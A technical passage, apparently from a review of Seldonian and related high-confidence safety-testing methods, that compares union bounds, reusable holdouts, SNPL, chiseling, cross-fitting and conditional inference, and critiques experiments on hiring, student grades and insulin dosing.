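A clinic that tests a list of rules in order until one passes can have an error rate of kδ after k tests, but if it stops at the first failure instead, the rate stays at δ, however long the list is. However, one failure near the start then ends the search, even if every later rule would have passed. To reduce this risk, the user can start from several places in the order and divide δ among them. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that both versions approved rules much more often than the plain union bound did.

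Bretz and colleagues devised a more general method that gives each setting a share of δ and connects the settings in a graph. When a setting passes its test, its share goes to its neighbours and makes their tests easier to pass. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case in which the first setting starts with all of δ, which moves to the next setting after each pass.

The ordering is usually obvious when there is only one cutoff, but for several settings at once, Angelopoulos and colleagues learn it from a separate part of the data. For losses without a known range, they use the central limit theorem, which makes the guarantee approximate.

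### Testing again as data accumulate

A clinic that keeps one rule and tests it again after every batch of 800 safety cases can also correct for the repeated testing. Suppose the rule's true harm rate is 8.8% and the clinic plans five tests, each with a 1% error rate, so that the total error rate is at most 5%. If each test uses only the newest batch, the rule has a 43% chance of passing at least once. If each test uses all the cases so far, the rule has a 58% chance of passing the fifth test alone. A single test with a 5% error rate on all 4,000 cases would pass the rule about 82% of the time, but the clinic would have to wait until all the cases were in.

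If the number of tests has no limit, the clinic can give the kth test an error rate of 6δ/(π²k²), because these rates add up to δ over infinitely many tests. Hoeffding's margin at the fifth test is then 1.5 times as wide as for a single test.

Confidence sequences are bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the clinic can check after each case and stop whenever it likes. The betting bounds can be used this way directly. By Ville's inequality, a gambler facing a harm rate of 10% or more has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 times her starting money at any point, not just at the end, so checking her balance repeatedly doesn't weaken the guarantee. The best confidence sequences shrink only slightly more slowly than an ordinary bound, by a factor that grows with the square root of ln ln n.

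This betting method corrects for repeated looks at a fixed rule. If the clinic revises the rule after looking at the data, the new rule needs a new gambler who bets only on later cases. If the clinic would adopt whichever of k rules passes first, each gambler's wealth has to reach k/δ.

### Limiting what a search can learn

None of these corrections suits a developer who sees a test result, adjusts the model and tests again, because nobody can list in advance the models this process might produce. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a solution in 2015 called the reusable holdout. The developer can access the safety data only through a program that reports a harm rate for any model. The program compares the model's harm rates on the candidate data and the safety data, adding random noise to the comparison. If the two rates roughly agree, it returns the candidate-data rate, which the developer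 could have calculated anyway. If they disagree, it returns the safety-data rate plus noise and counts that answer towards a fixed limit.

Noise helps because a developer can overfit to a safety set only by learning details of its individual cases. One case changes a harm rate over 800 cases by an eighth of a percentage point, and noise much larger than that hides the change. A real difference between rules also exists in the population, so it can still be detected despite the noise if the data set is large enough. With noise, the number of questions that can be answered grows roughly with n², where n is the number of cases, compared with roughly n when every question gets fresh data.

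The formal property is stability. A randomized procedure is ε-stable if replacing one case in the data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Privacy researchers developed the same condition, under the name differential privacy, to prevent outputs from revealing whose data went in. In *SNPL*, Cho and colleagues use a result by Bassily and colleagues to turn stability into a price. If an ε-stable procedure chooses what to test, the test on the same data keeps an overall error rate of δ if it runs at the stricter level

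δ′ = (δ − τ) × exp(−nε²/2 − ε √(n ln(2/τ) / 2)),

where τ is any number between 0 and δ, and the user picks the one that makes δ′ largest.

To keep δ′ from shrinking toward zero as n grows, ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n. With ε = 0.5/√n, a 5% test has to be run at about 1.7%. For the clinic's 800 cases, this ε would typically add noise of 7 percentage points to even a single harm rate, making the answer useless. With a million cases, the noise would be 0.2 points. The reusable holdout is therefore a method for very large data sets.

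It also needs someone to control access to the data. For public data sets that many teams download, Dale and colleagues suggest that each team test its hypothesis on a random subsample. If every team uses 1% of the records, the correlation between any two teams' results is at most about 1%. By their formulas, roughly 1,000 teams could then use the data with an error count only 10% more variable than if their results were independent, compared with 100 teams if a central office handed out separate pieces. Subsampling makes many simultaneous errors unlikely, but it doesn't reduce the average number of errors.

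### SNPL

Cho and colleagues built safe noisy policy learning (SNPL), a complete learning algorithm that uses stability. It is designed for randomized experiments in which the user knows every person's probability of receiving each treatment. The problem includes a finite list of candidate policies, a baseline policy, a goal to maximize and one or more "guardrail" outcomes that may not fall below a chosen share of their baseline values. The probability that SNPL returns a policy that violates any guardrail must be at most δ.

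1. Go through the policies one by one. For each, compute lower confidence bounds on its guardrail margins and take the lowest.
2. Add random noise to that number and compare it with a noisy threshold. Keep the policy if it comes out above the threshold, and stop after keeping η policies.
3. Recompute the bounds for the kept policies on the same data, at the stricter level δ′ and with a correction for η policies.
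4. Among those with every bound above zero, return the policy with the best estimated goal value. If there are none, return the baseline.

The noise in step 2 makes the shortlist ε-stable. SNPL then corrects for η policies instead of the full list, and adds a correction for stability. It also bounds the difference between each policy and the baseline directly, person by person, so it doesn't need the separate baseline bound of the 2019 algorithm.

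The finite-sample version is exact. It reweights outcomes by the known treatment probabilities and combines an empirical Bernstein bound with a union bound. The asymptotic version uses regression predictions to reduce the variance and relies on normal approximations. It also simulates how the policies' estimates vary together, which gives a less cautious correction than the union bound.

The main experiment used 2,949 policies for choosing who should receive text messages at a large technology company. A policy had to improve user retention without raising costs by more than 50%, and δ was 10%. Each setting had 300 runs, with samples drawn with replacement from about 13,000 records. The comparison methods were a union bound over the whole list of policies and three data splits, which used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data to choose a policy.

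With exact guarantees and 12,000 observations, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs, while no other method did so in more than 34%. Its average gain in retention was 150% larger than that of the next best method. With approximate guarantees and 1,000 observations, SNPL found a policy about one and a half times as often as the best alternative, but the union bound overtook it in average gain at 4,000 observations. SNPL never returned an unsafe policy. With 500 observations or fewer, up to 44% of the policies returned by one data-splitting method with approximate guarantees were unsafe. The Seldonian condition doesn't limit the share of returned policies that are unsafe.

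SNPL did much worse on simulated data with clearer differences between policies. With 2,500 policies and 1,000 observations, it returned a new policy in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the union bound and 51% for the split that used 25% of the data to choose a policy. That split also had the highest average gain, which fits the Seldonian practice of keeping most of the data for the test.

The size of the noise probably explains both results. In these experiments, ε was 0.1/√n and the shortlist had at most ten policies. With 1,000 observations, the formulas for the approximate version give a noise scale of over 800. The algorithm adds this noise to bounds on differences between average outcomes, where each outcome lies between 0 and 1, so the shortlist is almost entirely random. The noise shrinks with more data, but its scale would reach 0.1 only after tens of billions of observations.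 Cho and colleagues themselves say that the union bound can choose among all policies "rather than a random subset".

SNPL appears to have done better on the company's data mainly because it corrected for ten policies instead of 2,949. The company had used most of its roughly 1.2 million records to build a list of policies with good trade-offs between cost and retention, so ten random entries would often include an acceptable one. A user could get much the same benefit by choosing ten policies before looking at the test data and applying the union bound to those. If the earlier records had guided the choice, the ten would probably have been better than random ones.

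### Searching without seeing the test cases

In some problems, an algorithm can search at length without touching the test data, even though no fixed portion is set aside for testing. *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) presents an algorithm that looks for a group of people who benefit from a treatment on average. It starts with the whole population and tests whether the average benefit exceeds the user's cutoff, using part of δ for the test. If the group does not pass, the algorithm removes part of it and reveals the data of the people removed. Any machine-learning method can use the revealed data to decide which part to remove next. The algorithm repeats these steps until a group passes or it reaches its step limit.

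The method chooses the cuts without using data from people still in the group, so those data remain a fresh sample from it. This wastes little data, because people outside the group couldn't have helped estimate its average anyway. Cheng and colleagues also work out how the successive tests depend on each other, which lets them use δ more fully than a union bound would. The guarantee is exact for yes-or-no outcomes and approximate for treatment effects in randomized experiments. The clinic could use this method to find patients for whom its new rule is safe and keep the old rule for everyone else. But the method can only narrow a group, so it can't tune the rule the group receives.

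### Averaging over many splits

Under the standard split, the clinic trains its rule on 200 cases and leaves them out of the test. Cross-fitting uses every case for both training and testing. The clinic divides its 1,000 cases into five groups of 200, trains a rule on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set once. It then averages the five harm rates. Each case tests only the rule it didn't help train, but it helps train the other four, so the five results depend on one another and the ordinary central limit theorem doesn't apply.

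Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, proves a central limit theorem for this situation. The theorem allows models of any complexity. It requires independent cases, a condition that rules out extremely heavy tails, and a training method that converges to some limit as data accumulate. The convergence can happen at any speed, and the limit need not be a good model. Compared with a test on all n cases, a single split with a test share of π multiplies the variance by 1/π, and M repeated splits multiply it by (1/π + M − 1)/M. Cross-fitting leaves it unchanged. For the Seldonian split, where π is 80%, cross-fitting makes the interval only about 11% narrower. The larger gain is in training, because each rule learns from 800 cases instead of 200.

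Repetition also makes results easier to reproduce. Two analysts with the same data but different random splits can reach opposite conclusions, but their results differ less as each averages over more splits. Fava gives a measure of how far a p-value is likely to move if someone redraws the splits.

The interval describes the average over all the trained models. Five rules that average a 9% harm rate may include one at 13%, so a clinic that deploys only its favourite has no guarantee. It would have to pick one of the five at random for each patient, which has exactly the average harm rate. (Fava states that for yes-or-no outcomes, a model that averages the five predictions has the same mean squared error as the five have on average. That is true of absolute error, but the squared error of the averaged model is generally lower.)

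The normal approximation can fail when a new model and a simple baseline perform equally well in the limit, because the leading random terms in their estimates cancel and the limiting variance is zero. This can easily happen in a safety test that compares a new policy with the old one. Fava therefore first tests whether any of the split models beats the baseline and, if the test detects no advantage, extends the interval to include zero. This procedure can still overstate the advantage of a model that is very slightly better than the baseline, because the test may detect the advantage and leave the interval unextended. It doesn't overstate the performance of a model that is equal or worse, so the remaining error is the less harmful kind for a constraint that only forbids getting worse. A more cautious variant removes this error but has less power.

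### Conditioning on the selection

A union bound protects the clinic on average over all the selections it might make. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, argue that a guarantee should hold separately for each possible selection. They simulated data sets with several options, one of which was truly best, and computed a union-bound interval for whichever option looked best. The 90% interval contained the true value in 98.3% of all data sets, but in only 81.1% of those where the wrong option had won. A wrong option wins when chance inflates its result, which also shifts the interval away from the true value.

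The standard split already meets this stricter requirement, because its proof holds separately for each candidate the search might pick. Comparing margins does not show this advantage of splitting.

Full conditional inference gets the same guarantee from a single data set. It uses the distribution of the winner's result over only those data sets in which that rule would have won. Suppose the clinic's best rule shows 7.5% harm on 800 cases, and the rules' results can be treated as independent and normal. If the runner-up shows 10%, the best rule won clearly and its upper bound is 9.1%, almost the same as without correction. If the runner-up shows 7.6%, the bound rises to about 33%, because a near tie leaves very little information about the winner's true harm rate. According to Neufeld and colleagues, intervals built this way have infinite expected width.

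The method also requires an exact mathematical description of how the selection works. Statisticians have derived such descriptions for particular procedures, such as the lasso and regression trees, usually by assuming normality. The method doesn't suit exploration that nobody recorded, and deriving a description for the training of a neural network would be far harder.

In data carving, the clinic selects a rule on part of its data, then tests it on all the data, conditional on that selection. This recovers the information that the selection left unused, so it is strictly more powerful than splitting the data. Neufeld and colleagues note that the calculations can be difficult and that software is not readily available.

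### Guarantees, assumptions and costs

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound over l candidates | Exact with an exact bound; approximate with the t-tests of the 2019 algorithm | Candidates don't depend on the data | Each test runs at δ/l or less |
| Uniform convergence | Exact | Known range; a limited class of solutions | Wide margins, useless for networks that can memorize the data |
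| PAC-Bayes | Exact | Known range; a prior that doesn't depend on the data | Covers a randomized solution; margin grows with distance from the prior |
| Learn then Test | Exact with a known range, otherwise approximate | Model trained on other data; settings and their order fixed in advance | Separate training data; a smaller δ per test, or a stop at the first failure |
| Confidence sequences | Exact with a known range | One fixed solution | Wider than a single planned test |
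| Reusable holdout | Exact | All access goes through the guard program | Noise, which small data sets can't absorb |
| SNPL | Exact and approximate versions | Finite list of policies; known treatment probabilities | At the published settings, a nearly random shortlist |
| Chiseling | Exact for yes-or-no outcomes, approximate for treatment effects | The solution is a subgroup; the search sees only data outside it | Fewer test cases after every cut |
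| Repeated splits | Approximate | Training settles on a limit; variance above zero | Many training runs; covers only the average of the models |
| Full conditional inference | Exact if the estimates' distribution is known, otherwise approximate | A selection rule with a precise description | Extremely wide bounds after a near tie |

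## What experiments show about data needs and error rates

The proofs limit how often a Seldonian algorithm can fail, but only experiments can show how much data it needs and how well a quasi-Seldonian algorithm keeps its failure rate within δ. The original experiments appeared in papers from 2015 and 2019, and Thomas and colleagues present the 2019 experiments only as "proof of principle".

### Simulated job applicants

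In the hiring simulation, Thomas and colleagues set the limit ε to 0.1 and δ to 5%, varied the number of applicants from 100 to a million, and averaged the results over 200 trials. NDLR, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, needed about 300,000 applicants to return a line in more than half of the trials. QNDLR, which uses the t-test, needed about 10,000. NDLR never returned a line whose gap between the groups exceeded the limit, and QNDLR returned one in fewer than 5% of trials. Both predicted aptitude less accurately than least squares, because reducing the gap also reduces accuracy on this problem. Regression with a penalty for the gap always returned a line, but on small data sets the gap often exceeded the limit, even with a penalty weight that brought the average gap down to about 0.1.

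Hoeffding's margin alone accounts for about 265,000 of NDLR's 300,000 applicants, so a better search for candidates could hardly have helped.

The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If an algorithm's true failure rate were 1.5%, 200 trials would still show no failures about 5% of the time. A clean run of 200 therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.5%. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) gives the general formula, for a detector that makes no errors on its calibration cases. To certify an error rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, the exact binomial bound needs at least

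ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α))

clean cases, while Hoeffding's inequality needs ln(1/δ) / (2α²). The same formulas apply to trials of an algorithm. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most 5%, an experimenter needs 59 clean trials with the binomial bound and 600 with Hoeffding's.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
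| 32 | 8.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

These limits apply separately to each data set size, since the failure rate may change with size. They also count every NSF as a success, as the Seldonian condition does. If only 20 of 200 trials return a solution and all 20 are safe, up to 14% of returned solutions could still be unsafe.

A low failure rate may also be weak evidence about the safety test. With 300,000 applicants, NDLR tests its candidate on about 120,000 pairs and adds a margin of 0.094. A line with a true gap of 0.1 passes only if its measured gap is 0.006 or less, which is about 23 standard errors below the true value, so it was predictable without the simulation that such a line wouldn't pass.

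QNDLR's margin is much narrower, but its candidate selection doubles that margin in its forecast, so it rarely proposes an unsafe line. Its failure rate is below 1 in 500 at every sample size, according to a rough calculation. Even if its t-test erred three times as often as intended, 200 trials would probably show no more than two or three failures. The simulation also couldn't reveal the t-test's main weakness, because the applicants' scores come from normal distributions, for which the test is exact.

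### Bounds tested by themselves

One experiment in the 2015 paper tests the bounds without any candidate selection. Thomas and colleagues drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, and computed 95% lower bounds on its mean. They repeated this 100,000 times, enough to measure an error rate of 5% to within about 0.14 percentage points.

The exact bound, which cuts off large values, never failed. The t-test failed less than 5% of the time in small samples, and its failure rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The BCa bootstrap failed close to 5% of the time at every sample size.

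This is the most precise of the founding experiments, but it tests only the direction in which skew makes the t-test conservative. With 20 values from this distribution, the Edgeworth formula for skewed data predicts that the t-test's lower bound fails about 1.5% of the time, while the upper bound, which a user needs to limit average harm, would fail about 8.5% of the time.

The gamma distribution also has a mild tail. Thomas and colleagues describe it as similar to the tail of importance-weighted returns, but the largest of 100,000 gamma values would typically be about seven times the mean, while the largest of 100,000 weighted returns in their mountain-car example from the same year was more than 1,600 times the mean. BCa's accuracy on the gamma distribution is therefore weak evidence for its accuracy on real weighted returns.

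### Mountain car, gridworld and digital marketing

Thomas and colleagues ran their batch algorithm on the mountain-car problem, with 100 trials at each of four data sizes. With 50 trajectories, the version with the exact bound never changed the policy. It found safe improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when candidate selection used cross-validation. The BCa version needed the fewest trajectories, followed by the t-test version. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions reached an optimal policy.

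DAEDALUS2, the repeated version that keeps its old safety data, was tested on three problems: a four-by-four gridworld in which an agent loses a point at every step, mountain car, and choosing advertisements for website visitors using data from a Fortune 20 company. With BCa, DAEDALUS2 could guarantee an improvement after as few as 50 trajectories. It also made better use of its data than the batch algorithm, because each improved policy collected data from more promising behaviour. After 200 mountain-car trajectories, the t-test and BCa versions of DAEDALUS2 reached an average score between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for the batch versions.

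DAEDALUS2 made no errors in the gridworld or in digital marketing. On mountain car, its error rates were below 0.6% for every bound, with and without cross-validation. The performance curves average 100 runs each for the gridworld and mountain car, and 10 for digital marketing. If the error rates come from the same runs, a nonzero rate below 0.6% must be per safety test, because one failure in 100 runs would already be 1%. Each mountain car run had 18 rounds, so an error rate of 0.6% per test could mean that DAEDALUS2 accepted an unsafe policy at some point in about one run in ten. For digital marketing, ten runs without errors are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% per run.

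These experiments can't show how much harm reusing the safety data did, because Thomas and colleagues report no corresponding results for DAEDALUS, which empties its safety set after each accepted policy. Errors were also unlikely once the policies had improved, because the performance limit stayed fixed.

### Students' grades

In their experiments on real data, Thomas and colleagues used the records of 43,303 students from Brazil to predict grade averages over the first three semesters from nine entrance exams. Least squares, a neural network and a random forest all overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's, and the average errors for men and women differed by 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. QNDLR, with a limit of 0.05 on this difference, reduced it to 0.03, or to 0.01 with a strong penalty added. QNDLR always returned a solution, and its squared error was slightly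 higher than that of the standard methods.

The experiment used leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all students but one, predicts that student's grade, and repeats this for every student. Any two of the 43,303 training runs share all but one of their 43,302 students, so the runs are far from the independent draws of the data that the Seldonian condition refers to.

Even if the code drew a new random split into candidate and safety data each time, each line predicted only one student's grade, which isn't enough to determine whether that line was within the limit. The average gap of 0.03, accurate to about a hundredth of a point, is good evidence that QNDLR's lines were fair on average for this population. But it is almost no help in estimating how often QNDLR would return an unfair line on new data.

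The classification experiment came closer to the condition. Thomas and colleagues predicted whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness:

- Disparate impact: the lower of the two groups' rates of positive predictions had to be at least 80% of the higher.
- Demographic parity: those rates could differ by at most 15 percentage points.
- Equal opportunity: the false negative rates could differ by at most 20 points.
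- Predictive equality: the false positive rates could differ by at most 20 points.
- Equalized odds: the differences in false negative and false positive rates could add up to at most 35 points.

Each of 250 trials at each data size used a random training set and tested the resulting classifier on a larger set of other students. Both the exact and the approximate Seldonian algorithms kept their failure rates below 5% for every definition of fairness and every data size. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often returned unfair classifiers when they had few data, even under the definitions they were designed to enforce. With few data, the Seldonian algorithms often returned no classifier or a less accurate one.

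Here each trial has its own training set and its own ground-truth check, so the failure rate measures the probability that the condition limits. But all the trials draw on the same students. Two training sets of 20,000 would share nearly half their members, so results at large training sizes vary less than they would with fresh data.

*Tutorial E*, on the website for Seldonian ML's open-source toolkit, repeats the classification study with newer software. It uses logistic regression, a different search method and only the approximate version of the Seldonian algorithm. It also lists a limit of 20 points for demographic parity, whereas the supplement lists 15. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed slightly less data than in the original study and was again the only method that always satisfied the constraints. The newer version of Fairlearn reached nearly optimal accuracy with almost any amount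 of data, but for most dataset sizes it still violated the disparate-impact limit with high probability.

The replication supports the general pattern but is too small to confirm the error rate. Seldonian ML ran 50 trials per size, and even if none of the 50 fail, the true failure rate could still be 5.8%, which is above δ.

### Insulin doses

The reinforcement-learning experiment adjusts a calculator that people with type 1 diabetes use before meals. It computes

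dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + (carbohydrates in the meal) / CR,

where CF and CR are settings that have to suit the individual patient. Thomas and colleagues simulated one adult with software that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials. Each day, the calculator drew its two settings at random from ranges that a physician might choose. The algorithm then had to pick one of 27 narrower ranges, or keep the original. With approximately 95% probability, its choice must not increase low blood sugar, measured at every minute of the day with a penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall.

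In 200 trials, the algorithm began to return new ranges after about one month of data, and after five months it always did. (The supplement equates five months with roughly 180 days, which is closer to six.) None of the ranges it returned increased low blood sugar. Without the constraint, the same algorithm often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar.

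Thomas and colleagues point out that ensuring safety required little extra data here. From about 75 days of data, the unconstrained algorithm chose a safe range in at least 95% of trials, so it met the 5% limit without a safety test. The Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions frequently at about the same point, because its safety test had approved few candidates before then. Its good safety record in the later months is therefore due in large part to the objective, which led the search towards safe choices.

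The test was also far stricter than a 5% error rate requires, because it compared two bounds, each set at an error rate of 0.18%. Under a normal approximation, a range exactly as harmful as the current policy would pass in fewer than one in 10,000 data sets. Even with 27 such ranges, the failure rate would be below 0.3%.

The approximation may not always have been this good. The algorithm used a second, imperfect model of the patient to reduce the noise in its estimates. According to a footnote in the supplement, without this model it sometimes returned ranges that increased low blood sugar, though the probability was still well below 5%. Those failures could be due to heavy tails in the data or to errors in scoring, since Thomas and colleagues judged each returned range by a simulation of only 500 days.

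In smaller experiments with 32 trials each, the algorithm needed more data when the constraint counted only the time spent below 70 mg/dL than it did with the original measure, probably because most minutes then carried no information about harm. Users who define harm as a rare event can expect to need more data.

Another of these experiments put the objective and the constraint in conflict. The constraint forbade any increase in the time spent with high blood sugar, but each of the 27 ranges either violated the constraint or lowered the objective. The unconstrained algorithm still increased high blood sugar after a full year of data, while the Seldonian algorithm returned NSF in every trial. This is the hardest test in the paper because more data alone didn't make the search safe. However, 32 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.9%.

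Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiments on all ten adults in the simulator, again with 32 trials per adult and constraint, and found failure rates well below 5%. Testing more patients makes it less likely that the original result depended on a lucky choice of patient. However, the results don't establish the failure rate for any one patient, which is the rate the algorithm's guarantee covers.

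### Newer comparisons of exact and approximate tests

In *STaR-Bets*, Voráček and Orabona (2025) compared confidence intervals on simulated data, with 1,000 repetitions for each setting. They improved the betting bound by recalculating each stake from the factor by which the gambler still has to multiply her money and the number of bets left. She stops betting once she reaches the target, so she can't fall back below it.

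On one beta distribution, the t-test gave shorter intervals than the new betting bound, but they contained the true mean much less often than their stated confidence level. The betting bound's coverage was close to its guaranteed level, and its width approached the t-test's as the sample size grew from 8 to 256. On yes-or-no outcomes, the betting bound came close to the best possible interval. It was also tighter than the bound of Phan and colleagues on samples of 10 to 50, the sizes that bound was designed for. The comparison did not include Gaffke's bound, which was still unproven in 2025.

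*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* compares three exact upper bounds on the error rate, using 200 yes-or-no outcomes with a true error rate of 10%. Across 200 simulated data sets, the average 95% upper bound was 18.7% with Hoeffding's inequality, 15.6% with a betting bound and 14.3% with the Clopper-Pearson bound. A user with a limit of 15% would typically pass with the Clopper-Pearson bound and fail with the other two.

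Experiments on complete algorithms still mostly use approximate tests. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, built a Seldonian algorithm that transforms a data set so that any classifier trained on the result should treat two groups similarly. Their safety test applies the t-test to the predictions of an adversary, a model trained to treat the groups as differently as possible. On three real data sets, the algorithm kept unfairness within its limits, while six existing methods either broke the limits at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately. The proof assumes that the adversary is the most unfair classifier possible, but training only approximates that classifier, so a low failure rate with the classifiers they tried doesn't rule out a more unfair one.

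*CSPI-MT* (2024) presents two algorithms for improving a policy safely, also with approximate tests, and evaluates them on synthetic data and data from French job-search counselling. Their observed error rates were close to the allowed level, δ, and they found real improvements more often than existing methods did, especially when the data were noisy. An error rate near δ is more informative than the zero error rates reported in 2019, because it can arise only if the algorithm often considers unsafe policies, and it shows that the tests used nearly all of the allowed error.

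### How much data to hold back

The designer of an algorithm that splits its data has to choose how much to keep for the safety test. The founding papers use 20% for candidate selection and 80% for the test. The code in UMass Amherst's tutorial uses 40% and 60%, and the tutorial calls the best split an open question.

More safety data narrow the test's margin, while more candidate data help the search find a solution that meets the safety constraint. If the clinic moved from a 20/80 split to 40/60, it would have 400 candidate cases and 600 safety cases. In candidate selection, the standard error of an estimated 8.8% harm rate would fall from 2.0 to 1.4 percentage points. But a rule with a true harm rate of 8.8% would pass the exact binomial test only about 22% of the time, down from 27%. Whether the clinic benefits depends on how much the 200 extra candidate cases improve the rule it finds.

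*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) describes the same trade-off for controllers and classifiers. In its experiment on recognizing handwritten digits, the bound from a held-out test set worsened as a larger share of the data went to training.

The best split also depends on the bound. Suppose that in the hiring simulation the search always picks a line with no measured gap on the candidate data, so the only risk is that the line's true gap is larger. For a 50% chance of passing the t-test, the 20/80 and 40/60 splits need almost the same total number of applicants, and 30/70 needs about 3% fewer. For a 90% chance, 20/80 needs about 15% more applicants than 40/60, because a poor candidate is now the main reason for failing. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin is so wide that 40/60 needs nearly 30% more applicants than 20/80 for a 50% chance, and the best share for candidate selection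 is below 10%.

A 20/80 split therefore suits the loose bounds of 2015, and users of tighter bounds can give the search more data. A complex model would probably need an even larger share for the search, because it has to learn more than the two coefficients of a line.

The user can choose any split as long as the choice doesn't depend on the safety data. Trying several splits and keeping one that passes is another form of repeated testing.

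Some designs also divide the candidate data, using one part to build candidates and the other to choose among them. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests whether this wastes data in a system that decides which cases a model should handle and which it should decline. The standard version used half of the candidate data to build candidates and half to choose among them. Choosing with all of the candidate data, or with five-fold cross-fitting, did not increase the share of cases the system could safely handle. The median change was zero and the average was slightly negative, because candidates look too good on the data that helped build them.

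### A harder experiment

A rigorous check of the safety test would use candidates close to the limit. The clinic's designers could simulate a rule with a harm rate barely above 10% and apply the test to it without candidate selection. On 800 cases, the binomial test should pass the rule about 4% of the time and the t-test about 6.8%. Distinguishing a pass rate of 6.8% from the permitted 5% with reasonable reliability takes about 1,000 trials, and distinguishing 6% from 5% takes about 3,000.

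UMass's tutorial on running experiments uses 1,000 trials at each data size, from 32 to 65,536 points, and evaluates each solution on far more data than the algorithm trained on. This setup would be enough to detect the clinic's excess errors if the candidates were close enough to the limit for errors to occur.

Experiments on rare harms need fewer trials because failures are frequent. The solution with the rare disaster passes a t-test on 100 cases about 37% of the time, so 200 trials would show roughly 74 of these failures. As the data sets grow, experimenters should make the disasters rarer and more severe. They should also test upper bounds on costs with a long upper tail, a direction the gamma simulation did not cover.

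An experiment to measure the effect of data reuse would run a strong search over thousands of barely unsafe rules that harm different patients. It would search once using only the candidate data and once with access to the safety data as well, and each time test the winning rule with both an exact and an approximate bound. Comparing the four failure rates would separate the error caused by the bound from the error caused by reuse, two sources of error that the DAEDALUS2 experiments mix together.

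Experiments on complete algorithms should use an objective that rewards unsafe solutions, as in the insulin experiment on high blood sugar. They should also report the share of trials that end in No Solution Found (NSF) and the share of candidates that were unsafe before the safety test. An algorithm that proposes unsafe candidates in 2% of trials would meet a 5% limit even if its safety test approved everything.

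## Assumptions that no safety test checks

The founding experiments judged each solution on the same population or simulator that supplied the training data. Real users apply a solution later and often somewhere else, and a sceptic can argue that this difference matters more than the choice of bound. If a rule's harm rate rises from 9.75% to just over 10% after the clinic has collected its records, the clinic loses about as much as it gains by using an exact bound instead of the t-test, and the 800 safety cases would not reveal the change. Exact bounds also depend as much as approximate ones on accurate records and on a constraint that measures the right harm. On this view, the user of an exact bound also has only an approximate guarantee, and may have needed extra data to get it.

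Removing one source of error still helps, because the errors add up. If the bound fails with probability at most 5%, and the population has changed for the worse with probability 10%, the clinic ends up with an unsafe rule with probability at most 15%. An exact bound guarantees the 5% limit. It also makes failures easier to interpret. If far more than 5% of clinics end up with unsafe rules after an exact test, one of the assumptions must be wrong, because the formula can't be the cause.

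Users can also allow for some violation of the assumptions. If at most 1% of future patients are of a kind that the records don't represent, the harm rate can rise by at most one percentage point, so the clinic can test its rule against a limit of 9% instead of 10%. The guarantee is then exact as long as the 1% is right, but the test is harder to pass. The clinic's 60 harms in 800 cases would fail, since the binomial test against 9% allows at most 58. With more specific knowledge of what might change, a user can often make a less strict correction.

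### Independent cases

The binomial test treats 800 cases as 800 independent draws. If the cases come from 100 patients with eight visits each, and harms on any two visits by the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the harm count is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5 times its value under independence. A rule whose harm rate is barely over the limit then passes about 21% of the time.

The clinic can fix this by treating each patient as one case and using the share of that patient's visits that ended in harm as the outcome. These shares lie between 0 and 1, so Gaffke's bound applies and the guarantee is exact again, though with 100 cases instead of 800.

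That fix doesn't work for one long run of a system in which every state depends on the one before. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, derive a PAC-Bayes bound for such data that accounts for the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before a process's state no longer depends much on where it started. They report useful bounds for modern algorithms on several continuous control tasks. But estimating the mixing time from the data adds a new approximation.

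### A different mix of people

A rule can become unsafe when the mix of people it applies to changes, even if it treats each person the same. Suppose the clinic's new rule harms 20% of patients over 65 and 5% of younger ones. If a fifth of the patients are over 65, the overall harm rate is 8%. If that share doubles, the rate rises to 11%.

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces Shifty, a class of Seldonian algorithms for this situation. Shifty bounds g on the population where the user will apply the solution, without any data from that population. It assumes that the proportions of some demographic groups change but the distribution of people's other characteristics within each group does not. The user has to name the groups and give their new proportions, exactly or as intervals.

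The method reweights the safety data. A group that will become more common counts for more, by the factor

φ(t) = (new proportion of group t) / (old proportion of group t).

In the example, an older patient gets a weight of 2 and a younger one a weight of 0.75. Suppose the 800 safety cases are 160 older patients, with 32 harms, and 640 younger ones, also with 32 harms. The ordinary binomial test passes this rule, because 64 harms are within its limit of 65. The weighted harm rate is (32 × 2 + 32 × 0.75) / 800 = 11%, so the rule fails even before the test adds a margin.

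Many fairness constraints concern only some of the people. A false positive rate, for instance, covers only those whose true label is negative. With ξ for the event that a person belongs to this set and q(t) for the new proportion of group t, the weight becomes

φ(t) = Pr(ξ | t) q(t) / [Pr(t | ξ) × Σ Pr(ξ | t′) q(t′)],

where the sum runs over all groups. Giguere and colleagues prove that the weighted average is then correct on average for the new population.

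If the user gives intervals, Shifty uses the highest upper bound across all the mixes that the intervals allow. This requires no union bound, even though there are infinitely many mixes, because only the bound for the true mix has to hold. The true mix is one of those allowed, so the highest bound is at least as high as the bound for the true mix.

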